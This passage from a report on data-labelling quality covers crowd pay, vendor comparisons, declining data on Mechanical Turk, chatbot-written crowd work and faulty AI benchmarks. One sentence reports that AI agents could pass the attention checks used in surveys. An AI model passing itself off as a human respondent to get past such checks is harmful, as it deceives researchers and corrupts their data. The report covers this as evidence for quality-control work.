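A larger and more recent experiment found no consistent benefit from bonuses. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people on Prolific to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables in company reports. Participants believed an AI system had suggested the figures. The researchers varied whether people could earn a performance bonus, whether they had to correct any figure they flagged as wrong, and whether the first three of the ten suggestions were right or wrong.

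Having to supply the correction led people to accept more wrong suggestions. Their attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured a week earlier, predicted accuracy better than anything else, and sceptics caught more errors. Larger bonuses could still help, as could the planted mistakes that Yin and colleagues propose. But the result suggests that a buyer can improve checking more by making corrections easy than by offering a typical bonus.

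*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of methods for annotating text, concludes that bonuses can improve accuracy, depending on how hard the task is and how clear the criteria are. Because a flat payment per item penalises careful annotators, the review recommends hourly rates based on how long people actually take, with more pay for difficult items.

### Who takes the job and how hard they try

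Most of these experiments varied pay after people had accepted the job, so they measure how pay affects effort. A higher advertised rate may also change who applies. Hassairi (2016), in *Effort, Wage Premia, and Reservation Wages*, tried to separate the two effects. On Mechanical Turk, people in the United States tagged sets of five pictures and flagged any picture unsuitable for sensitive viewers. A program gave each person a new random rate, from 5 to 50 cents a set, every day for six days. Almost 1,800 people completed about 42,000 sets.

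Because the rates were random, Hassairi could estimate how much more accurately people worked on better-paid days. To measure how pay affects who chooses to work, Hassairi used the lowest rate each person ever worked for as a sign of what their time was worth. People with a higher minimum were more accurate, which fits the idea that low rates lose good annotators.

The selection effect was about twice as large as the effort effect by Hassairi's headline estimate, and about four times as large in the paper's preferred statistical model. Neither effect was large in practical terms. In these models, raising the rate from 5 cents to 50 would add only 0.1 to 0.2 correct flags per set of five. People who never worked for less than 50 cents would get about 0.4 more right than people who accepted 5 cents. These figures are probably too high, because the models allow scores above the maximum of five.

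The evidence for selection also rests on a rough measure, which counts someone who came only once, on a day when the rate was 40 cents, as unwilling to work for less. The effort result depends on the method too. When Hassairi averaged each person's results, higher pay went with lower accuracy, and on people's first sets pay had no significant effect.

The content of the pictures made a much larger difference than pay. When all the pictures showed things like gangrene or autopsies, people got about 1.4 fewer flags right out of five than when none did. Some of these wrong flags may be honest disagreements, because the researchers chose the unpleasant pictures by search term and treated all of them as unsuitable. If so, a clearer rule about what to flag might have improved the results more than a tenfold pay rise.

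### Whether the market hides the effect of pay

Kingsley, Gray and Suri (2015), in *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets*, argue that the design of Mechanical Turk may explain why higher pay doesn't bring better work there. Buyers could see an annotator's approval rating, but annotators couldn't see how often a buyer rejected work or whether it answered questions. Each buyer also set one non-negotiable rate for everyone in advance. A good annotator might therefore never find the task that suited her, and a buyer that raised its rate might get much the same people as before.

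The researchers surveyed 317 annotators and drew on 48 interviews. They also posted a task asking people to mark their location on a map and say how they had found the task. Almost half of the 4,856 responses came from people who found it through outside forums, which suggests that many annotators did not rely on the platform's own search. On one day in August 2014, a tenth of buyers had posted 98–99% of all tasks, so annotators had few alternatives if they disliked the largest buyers' terms.

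Later work supports part of this argument. In *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2018) set up 36 buyer accounts on Mechanical Turk and gave them good ratings, bad ratings or none on Turkopticon, a separate website where annotators rate buyers. Buyers with good ratings recruited annotators about 50% faster than unrated ones and twice as fast as those with bad ratings. The researchers estimated that an unrated buyer would have to double its pay to recruit as quickly as a well-rated one.

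Advertised rates were a poor guide to what annotators would earn per hour. A research assistant did jobs for buyers without knowing their ratings. Buyers with good and bad ratings promised similar pay, but jobs for the well-rated buyers paid 40% more per hour because they took less time and those buyers rejected less work. For example, suppose two buyers each offer 10 cents a task. If the first buyer's task takes a minute and the buyer accepts every submission, an annotator earns $6 an hour. If the second buyer's task takes 72 seconds and the buyer rejects one submission in seven, she earns about $4.30.

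An unknown buyer may get little benefit from a higher rate until annotators trust the buyer. Good ratings brought Benson and colleagues more workers but did not change the quality of the work. This supports the claim that poor information slows recruitment, but not that it hides an improvement in quality.

Poor information also can't explain every disappointing result. Mason and Watts assigned people to different pay rates, so nobody had to search for the better-paid version. Frictions could hide an improvement in who applies, but they wouldn't hide the same people trying harder. Kingsley and colleagues couldn't measure how much the frictions mattered because they had no similar platform without these problems for comparison. Buyers could also get round the single rate by paying bonuses or reserving well-paid tasks for people they had tested.

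### Four annotation companies against Mechanical Turk

The surgical-video experiment by Rädsch and colleagues compared suppliers instead of rates of pay. It produced 57,648 annotated images from 4,050 different frames of keyhole operations. Of the 924 annotators, 708 worked on Mechanical Turk and 216 at the four annotation companies, which also used 34 reviewers. The companies chose their own staff and didn't know they were in an experiment.

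On Mechanical Turk, the researchers accepted only workers with an approval rate of at least 98% and more than 5,000 completed tasks, a stricter standard than most studies use. Even so, about 20% of the images from the platform were spam, meaning deliberately poor work submitted for the payment. An engineer checked every image and found no spam from the companies. Each company's share of images without a severe error, such as a missed instrument or an outline around something that wasn't an instrument, was also more than twice that of Mechanical Turk.

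The companies were also cheaper than Mechanical Turk, with a median saving of 61.1%, even though their prices included internal review. The most expensive company charged 81.5% of the Mechanical Turk cost, or about 65% per usable image if the buyer also had to pay for spam on Mechanical Turk. These results contradict the idea that a cheap bid means poor labels.

These results don't show that lower wages produce better labels, because the researchers published neither the companies' wages nor their names. A company can charge less per image without paying a lower hourly wage. For example, an annotator on Mechanical Turk might spend ten minutes on an image and get 80 cents of the $1 price. A company might charge 40 cents and pay its annotator 24 cents for three minutes' work. Both annotators would earn $4.80 an hour.

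Part of the price difference may come from how the researchers divided the work. Each person on Mechanical Turk outlined only four images, while each company annotator outlined 72. If everyone needs ten minutes to read the instructions and five minutes to outline each image, a Mechanical Turk worker spends 7.5 minutes per image and a company annotator about 5.1. The researchers followed normal practice for each kind of supplier, so the comparison is realistic, but a buyer could narrow the gap by giving each Mechanical Turk worker more images.

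The two groups also used different annotation software, because the companies' tool wasn't available on Mechanical Turk. The researchers had chosen companies with good working conditions and long experience of large orders, so the results may not apply to an unknown vendor that makes an unusually low bid. The experiment covered only one task. Requiring a 98% approval rate failed to keep out spammers, but Yelp chose annotators by testing them on the task itself, which the researchers didn't do.

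### Pictures helped, but longer text did not

*Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) looked more closely at the three versions of the instructions. Its numbers of images, companies and Mechanical Turk workers match those in the later paper's supplier comparison, so the two papers almost certainly share labels. They are therefore not independent evidence that companies do better.

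The middle version had 446 words, with more definitions and counterexamples than the shortest. The longest added pictures, including examples of rare cases. The researchers measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 1 is perfect. The box drawn 10 pixels too far to the right in the pedestrian example has a Dice score of 0.90 and an intersection over union of 0.82.

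Longer text made almost no difference. Severe errors rose by a median of 0.4% across the five suppliers, and the typical Dice score didn't change. Adding pictures to that text cut severe errors at every supplier, by 13.6% to 52.3% (median 33.9%). Most of the improvement was on difficult images, where instruments overlapped or the light was poor.

Adding pictures to the instructions reduced severe errors by about a third at the companies and by 13.6% on Mechanical Turk. It raised the median Dice score by 20% on Mechanical Turk but by less than 2% at the companies. With the shortest instructions, the typical company had already scored 0.93, compared with 0.67 on Mechanical Turk. Better instructions narrowed this gap, but the companies still scored higher.

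The researchers surveyed 363 people at five annotation companies and kept 298 responses after removing unreliable ones. Annotators named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work, ahead of difficulty concentrating. They expected both longer text and pictures in the instructions to help, but only the pictures did. A buyer that adds a paragraph to its guidelines after every mistake may therefore gain very little.

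### What internal review added

Annotation companies often cite review as a reason to pay more. In the surgical experiment, reviewers looked at every image and could change anything they thought was wrong, but Rädsch and colleagues found that with the longer instructions, review raised a company's median Dice score by less than 2% at best.

Improvements to the worst images may not change the median, so the researchers also counted severe errors. Review removed only a small share of them, and more expensive companies didn't review any better than cheaper ones. Annotators whose instructions included pictures did far better than those given the shortest text instructions, even after reviewers corrected the second group's work.

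One likely reason is that the reviewers had the same instructions as the annotators. If the instructions don't specify whether a bandage counts as a medical instrument, a reviewer won't know either. The researchers also refused to answer the companies' questions about the instructions, to avoid giving any company an advantage. In a normal order, a reviewer might spot an unclear rule and ask the buyer about it, so review could be more useful in practice than it was in this study.

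Review did help with some kinds of image. Reviewers were more likely to improve an image's labels if instruments crossed, lay in shadow or were partly hidden, so a buyer could ask the vendor to review only those images. If review costs 10 cents an image and a fifth of 100,000 images are difficult, reviewing every image costs $10,000, while reviewing only the difficult ones costs $2,000 plus the cost of finding them.

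These results concern the vendor's own review. They don't mean that a buyer can stop checking, because the buyer's inspections also give the vendor a reason to be careful. The company annotators knew that someone would look at their work, and the experiment had no group that expected its work to go unchecked.

### What to pay for first

The case for spending more is strongest for instructions with pictures of difficult examples. If an expert spends a week preparing them at a cost of $3,000, they add 0.6 cents per box to an order of 500,000 boxes, whereas paying 2 cents more per box would cost $10,000. On an order of 5,000 boxes, the instructions would add 60 cents per box, so a small buyer might do better to label the difficult cases itself.

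Selecting good annotators comes next. Hassairi found that who took the job mattered more than whether higher pay made the same people try harder, and Rädsch and colleagues found large differences between suppliers that price didn't explain. Buyers can't rely on approval ratings to choose annotators, because so much spam came from people with excellent ratings. Test tasks are safer because they measure the work the buyer wants.

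Bonuses are worth trying when a pilot shows that annotators are more accurate when they spend more time. The bonuses should be large enough for annotators to notice and tied to a target they can reach. The evidence for full review by the vendor is weaker, at least when reviewers know no more than the annotators.

There is little direct evidence on whether training improves accuracy. Some people in Hassairi's experiment had to pass a 15-question exercise before they could start, and they were no more accurate than those who only had to read the guidelines. But the exercise was about choosing tags, and Hassairi measured accuracy on flagging unsuitable pictures, so the experiment is a poor test of whether training works.

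Among ways to improve accuracy, a higher basic rate has the least consistent evidence behind it. A buyer may still need to pay more to finish on time, keep experienced people or pay fairly. Hassairi's experiment lasted only six days, and Ho and colleagues' tasks took about nine minutes on average. Experiments that short can't show whether years of low pay drive good annotators away.

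## Declining data quality on crowdsourcing platforms

Most of the published evidence on whether crowdsourced work has got worse comes from academics who ran surveys on Mechanical Turk, because they sometimes had reason to repeat their questions years later. Their respondents were answering survey questions rather than labelling data, but they used the same website as annotators, with the same kind of accounts and approval ratings. The surveys can therefore show who was using the platform and whether its checks worked. They are less useful for judging the accuracy of any particular kind of label.

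### One survey, run four times

The longest comparison is by Marshall, Goguladinne and colleagues (2023), in *Who Broke Amazon Mechanical Turk?* They ran nearly the same survey about social media posts four times, always asking for people in the United States with an approval rate of at least 95%. They discarded any response with more than two faults, which included wrong answers to two reading questions, blank or nonsensical answers, and taking less than six and a half minutes.

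| Date of survey | Share discarded | Number discarded |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | 2.4% | 6 of 250 |
| April 2018 | 5.2% | 26 of 500 |
| February 2019 | 12.4% | 62 of 500 |
| June 2022 | 88.8% | 222 of 250 |

Two people judged the 2022 responses separately and agreed on 241 of the 250 before discussing the other nine, so the last figure doesn't depend on one harsh judge.

Marshall and colleagues blame poor English more than cheating. When the survey asked people to describe the last time they had removed something from a social network, almost 10% gave a time of day, such as "11:00 PM". Another question asked where two characters in the survey, Greg and Homer, worked. The survey had named the company, Xiblix, four times, but at least 17 people gave answers connected with *The Simpsons*. They had apparently typed the question into a search engine, which is a lot of effort for someone who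 only wants to click through and get paid.

Other answers looked more suspicious. Five accounts submitted answers saying that a character called Susie was looking for a job as a "women", and later answers from all five showed similar misreadings of the questions. Either a few people were working together or one person had several accounts.

Marshall and colleagues point out that drawing a box only requires someone to understand the directions, so the 89% does not mean that nine boxes in ten would have been wrong. A person with weak English can outline a pedestrian as well as anyone, though she may miss a written rule about people wheeling bicycles and then break it every time. Comparing two chatbot answers in English is much more like answering the survey, and the same people would probably do it badly.

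The failure of the reading questions is more relevant, because they work like gold questions. Of the 222 discarded responses, 69 had both answers right, as did 26 of the 28 good ones. Screening on those two questions alone would have kept 95 responses, nearly three-quarters of them bad. Workers had long used online forums to warn one another about such checks.

The bad responses were also biased in the same direction. Respondents rated 25 statements on a scale of 1 to 7, and in 2013 the average ratings of the most and least popular statements were 4.23 points apart. In 2022, before any cleaning, the gap was 0.65, because people mildly agreed with everything. Collecting more responses of this kind wouldn't have cancelled out the error.

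### The alarm of 2018

Researchers first became worried in the summer of 2018, when many found nonsense in their results and suspected that bots were filling in surveys. Chmielewski and Kucker (2020), in *An MTurk Crisis?*, compared four waves of data from before, during and after that summer. During the summer, more people failed checks on their answers, a widely used personality questionnaire became less reliable, and well-established findings failed to replicate. The problems continued to some extent afterwards, but screening out suspect responses reduced the damage.

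Bots were a small part of the problem. A group of political scientists re-examined 37 surveys they had run on Mechanical Turk since 2013, with more than 24,000 respondents, all supposedly in the United States. In the summer and autumn of 2018, about 20% of respondents were either abroad or using a virtual private server, which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else. But the share had already been over 15% in April 2015, so part of the problem that alarmed people in 2018 had existed for years before they noticed it.

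The exact locations of the hidden respondents are unknown. TurkPrime, a company that helps researchers recruit on Mechanical Turk, showed people a picture of an eggplant and asked what it was. A little over half of those with concealed locations called it a "brinjal", the usual word in Indian English. Among respondents whose foreign location was visible, the largest group was in Venezuela. The Monkey Cage's *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research about everything* (2018) describes Venezuelans explaining on forums how they got round Amazon's controls, such as by having a relative in the United States open an account for them. The economic collapse that drew Venezuelans into image labelling was probably bringing them to Mechanical Turk as well.

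Some workers who hid their location still did good work. The political scientists ran a new survey of 1,440 people in September 2018 and removed those who failed either of two attention checks. Of the rest, 48% of the people with concealed locations failed at least one of five further tests, such as giving an age that matched their year of birth, compared with 32% of those who were visibly abroad and 9% of the others. Ordinary attention checks were a weak filter, since concealed or foreign respondents made up 27% of the full sample and still made up 17% after the removals.

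In October the same group took the more direct step of blocking suspicious internet addresses at the start of a survey. This turned away 85 of the 406 people who tried to take it, and none of the 85 appealed. A labelling buyer could do the same but would lose some good annotators, since about half of the people with hidden locations had passed all five tests.

Amazon acknowledged identity fraud on the platform in 2019 and had taken measures against it by 2020. A second group of political scientists surveyed 2,000 people in August 2018 and 409 in July 2020, with the same entry requirements. The share with suspicious internet addresses fell from about 20% to 10%, apparently because of Amazon's measures, but the share giving several implausible answers about themselves rose from 6% to 21%. In 2020, a fifth of respondents claimed to have an artificial limb. Counting both problems, about 25% of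 responses were untrustworthy in 2018 and 27% in 2020.

### Vetted workers and rival platforms

TurkPrime, which later became CloudResearch, responded by testing Mechanical Turk's workers itself. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* reports that the company assessed about 165,000 people, approved roughly 100,000 and blocked the other 65,000. The paper compared 900 people from the approved group, the blocked group and an ordinary sample of workers with approval rates of at least 95%. It concludes that Amazon's approval rating no longer controls quality and recommends the approved group. In *Assessing the Efficacy of a Participant-Vetting Procedure to Improve Data-Quality*, Rivera, Wilkowski and colleagues gave identical questionnaires to one sample from before the vetting and two from after it. They found that the later samples gave more reliable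 answers.

CloudResearch sells access to people it has vetted, and its staff helped to write both papers. However, a user of the service had a similar experience. Ryan (2020), in *Fraudulent responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, found plenty of fraud even with CloudResearch's default settings, which excluded people the company had flagged as poor. In August 2021 he added that people from the approved list had since done very well. Unlike a list of known bad accounts, an approved list excludes new accounts until they have passed a test.

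The approval rating was a weak measure of quality partly because Amazon approved work automatically if the buyer took no action within 30 days. If a fifth of an annotator's submissions are faulty but only one buyer in five checks them, buyers will reject 4% of her work. She keeps a 96% approval rate and can still take tasks that require 95%.

Newer platforms did much better than Mechanical Turk in a simple test. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, gave people 27 pairs of opposite statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Anyone who agrees with one should disagree with the other, so the answers should be negatively correlated. Most pairs were negatively correlated in samples of 100 people each from Prolific and Connect, CloudResearch's own platform. In two Mechanical Turk samples, of 400 and 600 people, more than 96% of the pairs were positively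 correlated. Neither common attention checks nor recruiting only people with long and excellent records solved the problem.

Careless respondents can easily produce a positive correlation between opposite statements. Suppose sensible respondents rate one statement 1 and the other 5, in either order, while careless ones rate both 1 or both 5. If each pattern is equally common within its group, the correlation equals the careless share minus the sensible share. Kay had found a correlation of 0.32 between being talkative and not tending to talk much in an earlier sample of 562 people on Mechanical Turk. In this simple case, that would mean about two-thirds of respondents were careless. Real answers are messier, so the fraction is only a rough guide, but random clicking alone would have pushed the correlation towards zero, not above it.

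Some researchers think the platform gets too much of the blame for poor data. In *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, Cuskley and Sulik (2024) argue that good data depends on how researchers design and screen a study. They discuss a mental-health survey whose researchers believed that only 14 of their 529 Mechanical Turk respondents (2.6%) were human. Readers took the figure as a judgement on the whole platform, although the survey's researchers had said it wasn't one. Cuskley and Sulik's objection to the 2.6% figure is fair, but it doesn't explain why respondents to the same questions gave sensible answers on Prolific and contradictory ones on Mechanical Turk.

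A buyer that changes platform still has to test people. In *A Front Row Seat to the Data Quality Crisis in Online Research*, Moss says that roughly 40% of online survey responses are unusable and describes click farms and rented accounts across the platforms that researchers use. He works for CloudResearch, which profits from concern about data quality, so the figure warrants some caution.

### Answers written by chatbots

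After ChatGPT's release, crowd workers could submit fluent English they hadn't written. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave an early estimate of how many did. Around the beginning of June 2023, the researchers paid 44 people on Mechanical Turk a dollar for each summary of a medical abstract. They also trained a program to distinguish human summaries from ChatGPT's, using 320 summaries by ChatGPT and human summaries of the same abstracts from a study published in 2019, before ChatGPT. The program was right about 99% of the time on summaries it hadn't seen.

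The program classed 21 of the 46 new summaries as machine-written, or 15 with a stricter threshold, which gives the widely quoted range of 33–46%. With so few summaries, the margin of error is wide. The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which supported the result. Five people typed their whole summary without pasting, and the program classed all five as human. Summarising is easy for a chatbot and tedious for a person, so chatbot use was probably less common in many other tasks.

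Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) later ran a larger study on Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. In July 2023 they gave the same task to 168 people and estimated that about a third used a language model. They then divided 720 others into nine groups to test ways of preventing this. With no countermeasures, the estimate was 27.6%. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers told people directly not to use a model and showed the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy the text. Disabling copy and paste worked about as well as the image. Asking people to use their own words, without mentioning chatbots, made no significant difference.

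Asking people afterwards whether they used a chatbot doesn't reveal much either. The researchers had strong evidence that 31 people had used one, such as an impossibly fast finish or leftover text from ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of them admitted it.

The machine-written summaries kept 40% of the important keywords from the abstract, compared with 31% for human ones, but they resembled one another much more. People who obeyed a direct request to avoid chatbots wrote slightly worse summaries than others who wrote their own. A buyer that just wants good summaries may therefore get worse ones by banning chatbots. It could also use a chatbot directly, probably for less money.

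These rates are out of date, and the share of machine-written answers on an unprotected writing task is probably higher today than in 2023. Veselovsky and colleagues noted that year that new tools could read images or work without copying and pasting, which defeats both of the hurdles they had tested. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that AI agents could pass the checks used in surveys. Workers have also used chatbots for labelling itself, as when the Brazilian fact-checkers asked ChatGPT to help classify posts for Meta.

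### When several annotators ask the same model

The main danger for a buyer of labels is that chatbot answers stop majority voting from correcting mistakes. Suppose three annotators answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 90% of the time, whether they work it out themselves or ask a chatbot. Annotators who work it out themselves make independent mistakes, but those who ask the chatbot all get the same answer.

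| Annotators who use the same chatbot | How often two annotators agree | How often the majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 97.2% |
| One in three | 84% | 95.3% |
| Two in three | 90% | 91.9% |
| All | 100% | 90.0% |

As more annotators use the chatbot, their labels agree more often but become less accurate. When two annotators in three use it, the majority label is wrong 8.1% of the time instead of 2.8%, and about nine in ten of those errors come from the chatbot. These errors are systematic, so a model trained on the labels will learn them. Dawid and Skene's method would give the most weight to the chatbot users, because they agree with one another.

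Gold questions don't catch workers who use the chatbot, because they get 90% of them right, the same as workers who answer for themselves. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time, its users would outscore their honest colleagues. A buyer that orders one label per item would then get better labels than before. But a buyer that pays for three would get only 95% accuracy if all three workers submitted the chatbot's answer, compared with 97.2% from a majority vote of three people working independently.

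Labels that workers copy from a chatbot do the most damage in test sets. If a buyer tests that chatbot against them, the chatbot will score 100% even if it is right only 90% of the time. A better model that corrects some of the chatbot's mistakes will score lower.

### How a decline could feed itself

Bad work can drive out good workers even if pay per task never changes, a variation on Ipeirotis's 2010 argument that Mechanical Turk was a market for lemons. As careless answers become more common, buyers add checks and reject more work, including some from honest annotators. If buyers wrongly reject 3% of an annotator's work, she can still take tasks that require a 95% approval rate, but at 6% she can't. Checks also take time. An annotator paid 50 cents for a five-minute task makes $6 an hour, and an extra minute of unpaid questions cuts that to $5. Some honest people leave, careless workers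 make up more of the workforce, and buyers tighten their checks again.

Suppose 10% of annotators are careless and never leave. Each year 10% of the honest ones leave, and half of their replacements are careless. After five years, the honest share will have fallen from 90% to 70%. If the percentage of honest annotators who leave each year instead equals the percentage of all annotators who are careless, the honest share falls to 49% over the same period. Checks that remove careless annotators quickly can stop the decline, but checks that mainly waste everyone's time speed it up. Gureckis (2021), in *Mechanical Turk*, similarly argues that checks in research should burden bots and inattentive people but not everyone else, and warns that piling up puzzles to catch bots may exhaust the real participants.

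The evidence covers only parts of this sequence. Marshall and colleagues show that bad responses rose and describe how survey designers added attention checks, minimum times and location tests. In *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers*, Fowler, Jiao and Pitts (2022) analysed almost 1,400 written comments about taking part in research. The comments document workers' frustrations but not how many quit. None of these studies followed the same workers from tighter checks through unfair rejections to leaving.

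There are also reasons to doubt the last step. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) recalls coming to the platform in 2015, when illness forced her to work from home, and relying on it as a full-time job. She writes that she had "no meaningful choice". Someone in that position is unlikely to leave over another minute of questions. Similarly, Dube and colleagues found that few annotators leave when one buyer cuts its pay, although they didn't measure how annotators respond to worsening conditions across the platform.

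CloudResearch's figures also suggest that most of the good workers had not left, since it approved about 61% of the people it assessed. A sample can still be poor when most workers are careful, because careless people may get to the tasks first. If the 39% whom CloudResearch blocked were four times as likely as the others to take a survey before it filled up, they would supply 72% of the responses. Marshall and colleagues' 2022 survey filled up in about two hours. A buyer in that situation could get much better work by inviting people it has already tested.

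### Other explanations for the fall

Changes in the tasks can't explain much of the apparent decline in Marshall and colleagues' study, since the last three surveys were identical and the first differed only slightly. Stricter detection could explain more of it. The scoring rules stayed the same, but the researchers admit that in 2018 they missed some answers copied from the web because they weren't expecting any. If they caught only half of the bad responses that year, the true rate of bad responses was about 10%, still far below 89%.

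It is harder to rule out that the 2022 data came from an unusually bad period. All the responses came from one batch on a Monday afternoon, and a few people with many accounts may have supplied much of it. Other researchers got very different failure rates around that time. In 2021, Gureckis made 300 people repeat a study's instructions until they answered every question about them correctly. About 16% needed more than three attempts, and he took that figure as the upper limit for bad data in that kind of study. In another of his recent studies, nearly 40% failed simple questions about how objects behave. The contradictory answers Kay found make it unlikely that the June 2022 results were due only to the afternoon sampled, but no single failure rate describes the whole platform.

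The pandemic brought many people who had lost other work to crowdsourcing platforms. Gureckis finds it more plausible that data quality fell because a growing share of workers needed the money and had learned to get through tasks quickly than because the newcomers were less able. An out-of-work bartender or Broadway actress should do fine on most tasks, he argues, and more competition ought to raise quality. Marshall and colleagues think lockdowns may have contributed to the decline, but they had already seen signs of poor English by 2018.

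There is strong evidence that answers to English-language surveys got worse, at least in samples chosen only by location and approval rating. Preference ratings and other work that depends on reading probably got worse too. There is no comparable series of measurements for image labels. Rädsch and colleagues found spam on Mechanical Turk, but this doesn't show a decline without an earlier measurement on the same task, and Yelp had complained of spammers as early as 2011.

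### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026. *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (Amazon, 2026) confirms that the platform closed permanently on 30 September. Buyers can no longer choose Mechanical Turk workers through SageMaker Ground Truth, Amazon's labelling service, or its tool for human review of AI output. They had until 30 October to approve or reject finished work, after which Amazon approved the rest.

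Amazon's decision to close Mechanical Turk may have had nothing to do with poor data. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) quotes a notice whose only explanation is that the decision followed an "assessment". TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* reports that Amazon gave no specific reason, and notes that AI was taking over some of the simple tasks the platform had relied on people to do. Falling demand could equally have led Amazon to close the platform even if its annotators had been careful.

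More than 500,000 people had once signed up. Some of them will look for similar work elsewhere, and so will the people who ran several accounts. Gureckis doubted in 2021 that newer platforms such as Prolific could avoid the same trouble for long. He expected bot makers to follow once enough of the money had moved to those platforms.

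## Quality failures in data bought by AI developers

AI developers pay annotation companies and expert networks to find good annotators, but some of the data they bought has still been bad. Developers rarely discuss faults in their training data, so outsiders learn about them mainly from leaked documents and unnamed insiders. Test sets are easier to judge because many are public.

### Scale AI's experts for Google

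From March 2023 to April 2024, Scale AI ran Bulba Experts, a project in which experts in the relevant fields were supposed to write training data for Google's AI systems. In 2025 the business magazine Inc. reported on the project using Scale's internal documents. According to Futurism, the documents describe contributors flooding the project with "spam", including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a GPT model. Inc. also questioned whether some contributors had the required qualifications.

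A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed Scale detecting and removing spam before delivery, according to ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025). Both accounts could be partly true, because a vendor with good filters would also have records of the spam it caught. The important figure is the share of spam in the delivered data. If 30% of submissions were spam and Scale caught 90% of it, that share would be about 4%. If Scale caught only 70%, it would be about 11%. Gibberish is easy to spot, so any spam that got through was probably fluent, such as false statements and AI-written reasoning.

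Inc. did not establish whether bad data reached Google, and there is no public evidence that Google trained a model on it. The documents are good evidence that Scale had trouble finding or supervising experts, but not that Google received poor data.

### What Meta's researchers thought of Scale

Zeff and Temkin (2025) reported in TechCrunch's *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI* that the relationship was under strain by the end of August 2025, less than three months after Meta bought nearly half of Scale. According to All Global News' summary of the report, *Meta and Scale AI Partnership Facing Challenges*, researchers at TBD Labs thought Scale's data was of lower quality and preferred two rivals, Surge and Mercor. TBD Labs, the unit at the centre of Meta's work on superintelligence, was working with both.

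Buying from several vendors is normal, so the orders to Surge and Mercor are weak evidence by themselves of a problem with Scale's data. The researchers' reported dislike of the data is stronger evidence, because Meta had every financial reason to favour Scale. But the report relies on unnamed sources, gives no error rates, and may apply only to some products. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* argues that Scale's early success came from large pools of general workers who labelled images and text, while leading developers now want smaller groups of verified experts. These are different services, so a vendor can be good at the first and mediocre at the second. It is unclear from the reports whether Meta trained a model on the data its researchers disliked.

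### Broken tests in SWE-bench Verified

Expert work can fail even when the buyer checks it carefully. SWE-bench is a public set of tasks, taken from 12 open-source Python projects, for measuring how well models repair software. The model gets a problem report and the code from before the repair, and writes its own fix, which must pass a set of hidden tests.

Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had expert software engineers review 1,699 of them. Three engineers judged each task independently, and OpenAI kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these as a human-validated set, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

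OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The engineers found material problems in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things that weren't in the task description. One of these tasks came from a repair of three separate faults, but its description covered only one. Models often fixed that one and then failed the tests for the other two.

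The 59.4% error rate applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. It chose them because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts, and a model can fail a task because the test rejects correct answers. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the full set would be 16.4%. The true rate could be higher, because o3 would have passed tasks with overly lenient tests every time, so the audit would have missed them.

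Even a 16.4% fault rate was enough to make comparisons between the best models unreliable. A model that solved every sound task and failed all the faulty ones would score 83.6%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a parameter memorised from the software's release history. The tests required this parameter, but the task didn't explicitly ask for it. A model can therefore pass faulty tests because the answer was in its training data.

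It is unclear why so many reviewers missed these faults in 2024. One likely reason is that an overly strict test looks reasonable next to the fix it came with. The problem becomes obvious when a different, working fix fails the test. By 2026, OpenAI had 64 attempts at each task to learn from.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 to be broken.

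Models can pass broken tasks. The top model passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro and failed only 144 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, it must have passed at least 105 of them. Some tests were so lenient that they accepted incomplete fixes, and a model can also guess an unstated requirement. OpenAI uses such scores in decisions about safety and release, so faults matter whether they make scores too high or too low.

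### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test meant to stay difficult as models improve. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised it, and subject experts from many institutions wrote its 2,500 questions. The organisers offered prizes and wanted questions that leading models got wrong.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tried its agent on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and noticed mistakes in them. It then checked the text-only questions in those subjects using AI analysis and human experts. About 29% (±3.7 percentage points) had answers that conflicted directly with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes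 on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully.

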